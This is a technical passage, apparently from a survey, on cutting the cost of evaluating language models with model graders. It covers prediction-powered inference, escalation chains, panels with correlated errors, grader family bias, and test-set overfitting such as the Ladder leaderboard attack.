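$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[g_i + \frac{\xi_i}{p}\,(h_i - g_i)\right]$$

where *T* is the number of responses, *g<sub>i</sub>* the cheap label, *h<sub>i</sub>* the expensive label, and *ξ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if response *i* got an expensive label and 0 if it did not.

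Dividing by *p* keeps the estimate unbiased. Suppose *p* is 10% and the cheap grader wrongly passes 50 of 1,000 responses. The expensive grader will grade about five of those 50, and each one lowers the total by 10, so on average the correction removes all 50. This is a form of prediction-powered inference in which the evaluator also chooses the size of the calibration set.

A high *p* uses up the budget on few responses, while a low *p* bases the correction on few expensive labels. The best value is

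$$p^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{\text{MSE}}{\operatorname{Var}(H)-\text{MSE}}}$$

where *c<sub>g</sub>* and *c<sub>h</sub>* are the costs of a cheap and an expensive label, Var(*H*) is the variance of the expensive grader's labels, and MSE is the average squared difference between the two graders' labels. For right-or-wrong labels, MSE is simply the share of responses on which the graders disagree.

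Suppose a cheap label costs 2 cents and an expensive one $1, the expensive grader passes half of the responses (a variance of 0.25), and the graders disagree on 10%. Under the formula, the evaluator sends √(0.02 × 0.10 / 0.15) = 11.5% of responses to the expensive grader. Getting 1,000 labels from the expensive grader alone would cost $1,000. The evaluator can get the same precision from about 4,060 cheap labels ($81) and 469 expensive ones ($469), for a total of $550, or 55% of the cost.

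The next table repeats the calculation for other graders, still with a variance of 0.25.

| Agreement between the graders | Share sent, cost ratio 1/50 | Budget needed, cost ratio 1/50 | Share sent, cost ratio 1/1,000 | Budget needed, cost ratio 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 4.2% | 18% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 95% | 7.1% | 33% | 1.6% | 23% |
| 90% | 11.5% | 55% | 2.6% | 43% |
| 80% | 28% | 92% | 6.3% | 83% |

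Accuracy matters more than price here. Making the 90% grader twenty times cheaper lowers the budget from 55% to 43%, but replacing it with a 95% grader at the original price lowers the budget to 33%. If the 90% grader's labels were free, the budget would still be MSE / Var(*H*), or 40%.

Angelopoulos and colleagues assume there are always enough responses, but the method needs about four times as many in the example. If generating a response costs as much as an expensive label, the saving disappears.

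### When to drop the cheap grader

According to the same analysis, the evaluator should use the expensive grader for every response once

$$\text{MSE} \ge \frac{c_h}{c_h + c_g}\operatorname{Var}(H)$$

With a cost ratio of 1/50, the limit on the disagreement rate is 98% of the variance. If the system is right half the time, the variance is 0.25, so the cheap grader has to agree with the expensive one on more than 75.5% of responses. If the system is right 90% of the time, the variance falls to 0.09 and the minimum agreement rises to 91.2%. These minimums assume the cheap labels are already paid for. If dropping the cheap grader would also save the cost of its labels, the minimums are slightly higher, at 76.9% and 91.7% respectively.

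Recalibrating the cheap grader can make it useful again. Suppose it is right on 90% of both correct and incorrect responses, and the system being evaluated is right 90% of the time. The graders disagree on 10% of responses, so the rule rejects the cheap one. But only half of the responses it marks wrong are wrong, so recording 0.5 for those and 0.99 for the ones it marks correct lowers the squared error from 0.10 to 0.055. The evaluator then needs about 76% of the original budget. Angelopoulos and colleagues recalibrate their cheap graders in a similar way, using a set of responses that have both labels.

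### Sending uncertain responses more often

A random share ignores the fact that some responses are harder to grade than others. In the active version of the method, the probability of an expensive label depends on the response:

$$\pi(x) = \min\left(\gamma\sqrt{u(x)},\,1\right)$$

Here *u*(*x*) is the cheap grader's expected squared error on response *x*, and *γ* is a constant that depends on the costs and the graders' errors. The correction for each response uses *π*(*x*) in place of *p*, so the estimate stays unbiased. If the cheap grader returns a probability *g* that the response is correct, a simple estimate of *u*(*x*) is *g*(1 − *g*), which is largest when *g* is 0.5.

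Suppose the cheap grader in the main example is wrong on 2% of the easy half of the responses and 18% of the hard half. The average is still 10%, but the best policy sends 5.2% of the easy responses and 15.5% of the hard ones to the expensive grader. This lowers the required budget from 55% to 46%. If the uncertainty estimates were reversed, so that the evaluator sent 15.5% of the easy responses and 5.2% of the hard ones, the required budget would be 97%.

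Overconfidence is especially harmful. If a response has only a 1% chance of getting an expensive label, an error found there counts 100 times, so a few such errors can make the estimate very noisy. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows this with survey data on a presidential candidate's approval. When a poorly trained model chose whom to survey, the result was less precise than with random selection. The paper proposes mixing the model's selection probabilities with uniform ones, in proportions estimated from the data. In large samples this is no worse than either method alone, if the estimate of the best mixture is good.

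### A 4B grader and a larger one

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. The expensive grader, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, judged each pair ten times, five times in each order, and the majority judgment became its label. The cheap grader was Gemma-3 4B, fine-tuned on comparisons between other systems to predict Gemini's labels. The fine-tuning comparisons also supplied the values for the formulas.

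To estimate the win rate with a typical error of 5 points, the active method needed about 40% of the budget that Gemini alone would have needed. Most of this saving came from having a good cheap grader, since sending a random share of comparisons to Gemini did nearly as well. The active method had a clearer advantage when the data included only the comparisons in the top and bottom quarters of Gemma's certainty.

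The gains were smaller when the evaluator had no earlier comparisons and had to learn the parameters from 200 responses labeled by both graders. An estimate with an error of 5 points takes at most 100 expensive labels, so those 200 already cost more than the estimate would have, and learning from scratch makes sense only when the estimate must be much more precise. On Seahorse, a set of multilingual summaries with human ratings, the cheap grader was poor and the gains were small even with perfect knowledge of its errors.

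A random share is probably the better default because it needs only average error rates, while the active version needs good uncertainty estimates for individual responses.

### Escalating when the cheap grader is unsure

Escalation accepts the cheap grader's verdict if that grader is confident enough, and otherwise sends the response to a stronger grader. It doesn't check the confident verdicts, so it can't correct any that are wrong.

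Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, add a statistical guarantee to this procedure. They arrange several graders from cheapest to most expensive, and if even the last one is unsure, the comparison gets no verdict. The user chooses a tolerated disagreement rate *α* and a failure probability *δ*. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the thresholds then satisfy

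$$P(\text{verdict agrees with people} \mid \text{a grader gives a verdict}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

To set a threshold, they start with a very strict one and count how often the accepted verdicts disagree with human labels in a calibration set, usually of 500 comparisons. They then compute an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate and loosen the threshold as long as the bound stays below *α*. For example, 12 disagreements among 100 accepted verdicts give a bound of about 17% when *δ* is 0.1, which meets a target of 80% agreement but not 85%.

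On Chatbot Arena, with a target of 80%, the results were as follows:

| Graders | Agreement with people | Comparisons with a verdict | OpenAI fees relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 77.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | 80.2% | 77.6% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8×7B, GPT-3.5 | 80.3% | 68.3% | 12.6% |

Both chains met the target in about 91% of 1,000 random splits, above the 90% that *δ* = 0.1 requires. The fees exclude the cost of running the open Mistral models.

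Small graders' own probabilities were too overconfident for this to work well. Jung and colleagues therefore prompt a grader several times, each time with a different set of example judgements to simulate a different person, and average the resulting probabilities. On one benchmark, this reduced the gap between Mistral 7B's confidence and its accuracy from 37 points to 8. The results in the table use one simulated person. With five simulated people and a target of 85%, the chain cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4 once per comparison, although calling GPT-4 five times would have cost more.

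Later work extends these guarantees. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) covers choices among more than two responses. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) tries a second evaluation mode on uncertain items before abstaining, which leaves fewer without a verdict. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025), experts label the items the models are too uncertain about. Choosing between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each item more than doubled the cost saving from using GPT-4o alone.

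### Missing verdicts and comparisons between systems

A guarantee about accepted verdicts does not cover the responses without an accepted verdict, and these are not a random sample. In Jung and colleagues' data, people agreed with each other less often on the comparisons without a verdict (81.5%) than on the rest (90.2%).

This can distort a comparison even if every accepted verdict is right. Suppose systems A and B each answer 80% of 700 easy questions correctly and 40% of 300 hard ones, so both have a true score of 68%. The grader gives no verdict on 60 of A's hard responses and 240 of B's, perhaps because B writes less clearly.

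| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy responses with a verdict | 700 (560 correct) | 700 (560 correct) |
| Hard responses with a verdict | 240 (96 correct) | 60 (24 correct) |
| Score on responses with a verdict | 69.8% | 76.8% |

B appears to lead by 7 points because the grader skipped most of B's hard responses. Jung and colleagues tested their thresholds on systems that were not in the calibration set, and the guarantee still held more than 90% of the time. But that test measured agreement across all systems together, so it can't rule out this problem.

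An evaluator can prevent it by requiring the last grader in the chain to grade every response it receives, or by having people label a random sample of the skipped responses and weighting the results. Publishing the share of skipped responses for each system would at least show where the risk is greatest.

### Escalation with newer models

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a chain without missing verdicts. The cheap grader was JEV, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible label and writes no text. It cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra, the expensive grader. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and if its average confidence was below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra judged the pair instead.

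| Pairs | JEV alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Chain | Share escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| Two new sets (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The savings were large on RewardBench, where JEV was as accurate as GPT-6 Astra, and much smaller on the sets that needed a better grader. On RewardBench, the chain was more accurate than either grader alone, because the two made different mistakes and JEV's confidence was usually low when it was wrong.

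The evaluator needs labelled examples of the task to set the threshold. Li, Miao and colleagues simulated setting it many times, with GPT-6 Astra as the expensive grader. When they chose the cheapest threshold that appeared to lose no more than 2 points of accuracy, the actual loss exceeded 2 points in 40 to 50% of simulations. When they applied the limit to a pessimistic estimate of the loss instead, this fell to about 5%, with around 100 labels. For the two new sets, the stricter rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99.

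A cheap grader also needs informative confidence. GPT-4.1 mini's confidence was high enough to settle only 8% of the JudgeBench pairs, so its chain cost 98% as much as GPT-6 Astra alone. Chains that started with GPT-OSS 120B or Gemini 3 Flash were cheaper but lost 7.4 and 4.4 points on JudgeBench, respectively. JEV's confidence was less informative when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one. On general responses without reference text, it identified JEV's errors no better than chance, although it averaged 0.91.

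*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found a similar difference between tasks with Claude Opus 5.5 as the expensive grader. On LLMBar, which tests whether graders recognise that a response follows its instructions, the chain matched Opus's accuracy of 91.7% when it escalated 17% of pairs. On JudgeBench, the chain reached only 92.3% when it escalated 60% of pairs, compared with 94.4% for Opus.

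Subramanian also tried using the expensive model to write a reference answer for each question instead of grading responses. In one test, each question had sixteen responses and the grader had to rank a correct one first. With a single reference answer from GPT-5.6, a newer version of JEV succeeded on 90.8% of questions. GPT-5.6 with reasoning succeeded on 91.2% when it graded all sixteen responses, at about sixteen times the cost. But on RewardBench 2, a broader test, reference answers lowered JEV's accuracy from 81.7% to 75.4%, probably because many of the test's questions have no single short answer. For questions that have one, buying reference answers may be a better use of the budget than escalation.

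### When the expensive grader is also a model

If the expensive grader is a model, these savings apply to estimating that model's preferences, not people's. Suppose the model picks system A in 75% of comparisons and people pick A in 65%. Sending a random share of comparisons to the model then gives an unbiased estimate of 75%, not 65%. The Gemma experiment estimated Gemini's preferences, although Chatbot Arena also has human votes. The choice of model can affect the conclusion, as indicated by the title of a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026).

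Escalation has the same limit, because it can't repair an error that both graders make. Li, Miao and colleagues found that JEV and GPT-6 Astra were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332 items where JEV reported a confidence of 1, so escalating these items would have corrected at most two errors. About 50 of the verdicts the two graders shared contradicted the benchmark's labels, though some of those labels may be wrong.

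A budget for estimating human opinion has to include human labels. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) combines a fixed set of human labels with labels from several models, and calculates how many to buy from each model or combination of models. In a test with 250 human labels on Chatbot Arena comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, the method relied mainly on Gemini 2.5 Flash when the budget was small, and also used Gemini 2.5 Pro when it was larger. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because its labels cost more than Flash's and correlated no better with human votes.

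In a second test, Gemini 2.5 Pro checked mathematical solutions after reasoning for 125 to 500 words. Longer reasoning made it more accurate but left a systematic bias, which correction with the reference labels removed. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach by choosing models for each item and buying more reference labels where those models are uncertain. In its experiments, this could give narrower confidence intervals than using a single model, but the gain depended on the models' costs, their error patterns and the labelling budget.

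## Panels of small graders and shared errors

An evaluator can take a majority vote of several small graders instead of paying for a stronger one. This works well if the graders make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones, so a panel usually helps much less than it would if its graders' errors were independent.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three graders are each right on 80% of responses and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

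$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 89.6\%$$

A majority vote of nine such graders cuts the error rate from 20% to 2%. At the cheap-tier prices given earlier, nine graders would label 100,000 responses for $315, compared with $2,800 for one top model. Voting lowers accuracy if each grader is right less than half the time. If nine independent graders are each right on 40% of responses, their majority is right on only 27%.

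The proposal to replace one large grader with a "jury" of smaller ones comes from Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Their panel consisted of Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, which come from three different developers. On three sets of factual questions with reference answers, they measured each grader's agreement with people as Cohen's kappa:

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
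|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more closely than GPT-4 did and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Voting explains little of the closer agreement, because the panel's kappa was at most 0.014 higher than its best member's, and Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel on HotpotQA. GPT-4 also had an unsuitable prompt, and telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

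The panel's clearer benefit was that its scores differed from the human scores by a more consistent amount across the evaluated systems. On questions that required several searches, the standard deviation of these gaps was 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

### Effective votes

Effective votes are the number of independent graders that would carry as much information as the panel. Let *k* be the number of graders and *φ* the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Correlation multiplies the variance of the panel's average error by 1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*, so the panel is worth

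$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

votes. However many graders the evaluator adds, this number cannot exceed 1/*φ*.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured *φ* for nine models from seven families, including large models and small ones such as GPT-4o-mini. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the models decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the most common of 100 human labels. The average correlation was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more graders with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

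All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3 32B, and about 94% for a majority vote of independent graders with the same individual accuracy. Even when all nine models agreed, their label was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since 36 of the 51 items came from the third of items on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all the shared errors, because the nine models were worth 1.99 votes on RewardBench, where one response in each pair is known to be better. The panel was right on 92.7% of those pairs and its best member on 95.5%.

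Adding more models didn't help. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) used 32 models on the same kinds of sentence tasks and found that the panel had 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes.

Asking one model several times is even less useful. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled repeated verdicts from Qwen3 models on LLMBar and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are equivalent to 1.04 independent votes. The 1.7B model's accuracy was 46.3% with one vote and 48.2% with five. Panels that mixed model families also performed worse than they would have with independent errors.

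### A panel that did beat its members

The number of effective votes doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. Suppose three-quarters of responses are easy and the rest are hard, and nine graders are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones, with independent errors within each group. Each grader is then right on 80% of all responses, and the correlation between their errors across all responses is 0.42, so the panel is worth about two independent votes. The majority is almost always right on easy responses but right on only 17% of hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 79%, slightly below a single grader's. Voting would have helped if most graders had been right on most of the hard responses.

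Majority voting did help in *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon project that checked product listings. Graders decided whether a listing's text supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it or left it open. Seven models from different families, each with three prompts, made 21 graders. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Even so, its majority was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single grader.

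Scarinci and colleagues also calculated the average accuracy of smaller panels:

| Panel | Number of graders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One family, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One family, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
| Three families, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven families, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Three families, three prompts | 9 | 93.7% |
| Seven families, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

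Three votes from different model families were better than three votes from one family with different prompts. The error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. Kohli found a smaller difference (about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across), and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Coming from different developers is therefore only a rough sign that two graders will make different mistakes.

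The reference labels in *SynthAVE* favour the panel somewhat. Each product had a label from the process that generated its text, and an expert reviewed that label only when the panel disagreed with it. The panel agreed with the label on the other 89% of products, so it was automatically counted as correct on them. Based on an audit of 400 of these, Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2% of all products still have a wrong label that the panel shares. The best single grader would have to be right on about three-quarters of these mislabelled products to match the panel, which seems unlikely.

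### Errors shared with the system being graded

A grader can also share errors with the system it is grading. If both believe the same wrong answer, the grader passes it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

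Kim and colleagues then used individual models' answers as the answer key for the others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often by more for models from its own company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was incorrect. A verified answer key should prevent much of this error.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found the same bias when nine models graded free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5 7B was right 41% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B was right 51% of the time.

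Goel and colleagues measured two models' similarity by how much their answers overlapped beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. All nine graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. The effect was larger for small graders. The researchers also compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. Panels of newer models may therefore make less independent errors, although the comparison does not explain why the errors converge.

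### Preference for a model's own family

Family preference is hard to measure because a grader may favour its own family's responses for being better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had graders from four open-weight families compare responses from the same families, and no model judged its own output. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's responses 16 points more support than it gave the others, while the Yi grader showed almost no difference. However, Qwen's responses were the strongest and Yi's the weakest, so these results may reflect response quality as well as family preference.

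Awuni and colleagues therefore compared different graders' verdicts on the same family's responses. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen grader and an average of 54.4% from the other three graders, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference was also 7.6 points for Yi, and it ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families.

Familiarity may partly explain why graders prefer text from their own family. On average, graders assigned about twice as high a probability to each token of their own family's text. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference.

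Precise criteria don't remove the preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check, such as whether code passed a given test. Qwen3 4B was 2.2 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when it had written the code itself as when an unrelated model had, but Gemma 3 12B showed no such preference. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of graders from five model families reduced the bias on a test of instruction-following but did not eliminate it.

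In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, graders ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than graders from other families did. That figure includes graders' rankings of their own answers, so it combines self-preference with family preference.

*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found no strong sign that graders favoured models from their own family. When *CoEval* (2026) removed every grader made by the same company as the system being scored, no ranking changed.

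These biases matter most in close comparisons between families. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the average lift was 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring systems in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard that uses a model grader. Changing the families on the panel changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel with equal representation.

An evaluator comparing a Qwen system with a Llama system should leave both Qwen and Llama graders off the panel. If the evaluator excluded only the grader from the same family as the system being scored, the two systems would face different panels, and one might be stricter. Even a panel with neither family can favour one system if its graders share more of that system's mistakes.

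### When a panel is worth its cost

A panel is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know which grader is best. On Kohli's main set of items, the nine models were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, a gain of 4.5 points over a grader chosen at random. An evaluator with enough reference labels can often find a single grader that does as well as the panel. On the two other sentence tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

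Small panels provide most of the benefit of larger ones. Five of Kohli's models were worth 1.96 votes on average, compared with 2.18 for all nine. For six of the nine, removing that model alone raised the panel's accuracy. Weighting votes by each grader's accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates graders' error rates from their votes alone, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent graders would have achieved.

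Choosing panel members that make different mistakes looks more promising. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members with models that ranked 15th or lower. The best replacements raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. They tried thousands of panels and measured the gains on the same items they used to pick the best panels, so gains on new items would probably be smaller.

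The vote split can also show which verdicts need checking. In *SynthAVE*, the majority was right on 98.8% of products when more than 85% of graders agreed, and on 65.1% when fewer than half did. An evaluator could send close votes to a strong grader, as in the escalation methods described earlier.

Voting can't correct an error that most of the panel shares, even if one member has the right answer. In the question-answering tests in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. The evaluator still needs reference labels for a random sample of all responses, including those the panel grades unanimously. The evaluator can then apply the correction methods described earlier, treating the panel's verdict as a single grader's label.

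## Overfitting by reusing test items and calibration labels

The methods described so far assume that nobody has used the test items or the reference labels to choose the system or the grader. In practice, developers score many versions of a system on the same items and keep the best one, and evaluators try several grading prompts on the same labelled responses. The best score is usually too high because it partly reflects luck on those items or responses.

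### The best of 50 equal systems

Suppose a developer tests 50 versions of a system on 200 items. Every version is truly right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each score has a standard error of 3.5 points, so some versions will score well above 50% by chance. With *k* equally good versions and *n* items, the expected best score is about

$$\theta + a_k\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

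where *θ* is the true score and *a<sub>k</sub>* is the expected highest value among *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution (1.16 for 5 draws, 2.25 for 50 and 3.24 for 1,000). The developer should therefore expect the best of the 50 to score 0.58. On new items it would score about 0.50 again.

The table gives the expected false gain, in percentage points, when every version is truly right half the time.

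| Versions tried | 200 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 | 5.1 | 2.3 |

Cheap grading makes large searches affordable. At the prices given earlier, grading 1,000 versions on 200 items costs $5,600 with the top model and $70 with the cheap tier.

Correcting for a noisy grader enlarges the false gain. The grader in the earlier examples (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7, J 0.6) would give the 50 versions an average score of 0.60 and the best one about 0.68. The Rogan–Gladen correction changes the average to 0.50 and the best score to about 0.63, which increases the false gain from 8 points to 13.

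Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because the versions all answer the same items and similar versions tend to get the same ones right. An easy set of items raises every score and gives no version an advantage. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). At a correlation of 0.75 it is halved, and the best of the 50 versions would score about 0.54. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that image classifiers are highly similar, and shows in theory and in experiments that this lets a test set be reused more times before overfitting.

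Picking the top scorer is still sensible when the versions differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the same as the noise, the top scorer out of 50 will score about 11 points above average, but its true score will be between 5 and 6 points above average. The developer can keep that version but shouldn't report the score used to select it.

### Choosing a grading prompt

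An evaluator who tunes a grader has the same problem. Suppose the evaluator compares 20 grading prompts on 50 labelled responses, and each prompt truly agrees with people on 80% of responses, again with independent errors. The formula gives an expected measured agreement of 91% for the best prompt. An exact calculation gives 90%, a slight difference due to the small number of labels.

The error can carry over into corrected scores. Suppose the chosen grader's sensitivity and specificity are both estimated at 0.9 from the tuning labels but are actually 0.8. The grader will pass 74% of the responses from a system that is right 90% of the time. The Rogan–Gladen correction then gives 0.80 with the estimated values, compared with 0.90 with the true ones.

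*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) describes a grader tuned on very few labels. The grader scores answers from ChatInvent, a drug-discovery assistant at AstraZeneca, on four qualities such as completeness. Five experts labelled 30 answers. The team chose Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader because it agreed best overall with the experts' majority among four candidate models. They then drew worked examples for its prompt from 20 of the labelled answers and tested the new prompt on the other 10. Agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86, on a measure that gives half credit for a label one step away from the experts'.

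Ten answers with four labels each make 40 labels, so the rise is equivalent to five labels moving one step closer to the experts'. Chance could easily produce a change of that size. The team compared only one tuned prompt with the original, so there was little selection at this stage. But they had already used the 10 test answers to help choose Gemini. Some may also have been answers to reworded versions of the tuning questions, since all 100 questions in the evaluation came from 20 originals. Granqvist and colleagues say the availability of experts limited the number of labels.

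In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retuned the prompts of two small graders, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemma 4 26B, while the graders scored streams of 500 chatbot turns. Each run could use up to seven prompt versions. In each round of one tuning method, a stronger model writes twelve new rubrics, and the system compares them with the current one on the same batch of labelled turns and picks the best of the thirteen.

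By default, the system writes new prompts from one set of records and compares them on another. Each chosen prompt then grades only later turns, so its error is measured on data not used to choose it. Retuning could restore accuracy after the mix of scores changed, but no tuning method or schedule was best in every setting.

### When each version depends on earlier scores

So far, we have assumed that all versions of the system were fixed before anyone saw a score. Developers usually look at one version's score before writing the next, so later versions depend on the test items. The resulting false gains are called adaptive overfitting. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual guarantees then fail because they require the system to be independent of the data that test it.

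Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how large the effect can be. Their example is an attack on the leaderboard of a machine-learning competition with yes/no questions:

1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Discard every list that scores below half.
3. For each question, submit the majority answer among the remaining lists.

Each remaining list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With 200 lists and 200 questions, the final submission would score about 71%, although its true accuracy is 50%. The best single list would score about 60%. The false gain grows with √(*k*/*n*), much faster than when a developer picks the best of a fixed set. A developer who keeps every prompt instruction that happened to raise the score accidentally does something similar.

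Both papers propose releasing less information about the test set. In Thresholdout, a method from Dwork and colleagues, the developer works on a training set, and an algorithm compares each training result with the corresponding test result. If the two are close, the algorithm tells the developer only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the test result with noise added.

The Ladder publishes a new score only if a submission beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the ranking was nearly the same as the original.

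Limiting feedback works because it limits how many different systems a developer could end up with. If a developer receives *b* bits of feedback (*b* yes/no answers), there are at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> possible outcomes, and the final system is one of them. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, its measured score is then within

$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score. For ten yes/no answers and 95% confidence, this is 16 points with 200 items and 3.3 points with 5,000. These are worst-case limits, and ordinary development usually does much less damage.

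### Less overfitting than feared

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet.

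The ranking of the models hardly changed, however. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. Later models also lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Overfitting should have had the opposite effect, because the developers of later models had more earlier results to build on. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images, and they recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of the new images.

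The similarity between models is one reason such test sets last. Blum and Hardt suggest another, that researchers who only check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested a third explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words, which leaves little room for accidental details of a test set.

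In one experiment, an AI agent running on a Claude Opus model developed models for eight machine-learning tasks, using scores from a separate validation set. Whenever the agent reached a new best score, another agent summarised its method in at most 32 tokens. A third agent, given only that summary, the training data and some starter code, matched the original result to within 5% in 38 of 41 cases.

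In a second experiment, the first agent saw only whether each new model beat its previous best, and it did as well as it had with full scores. With this limited feedback, scores on the validation set and on unseen data differed by at most 1.9 points across the five classification tasks.

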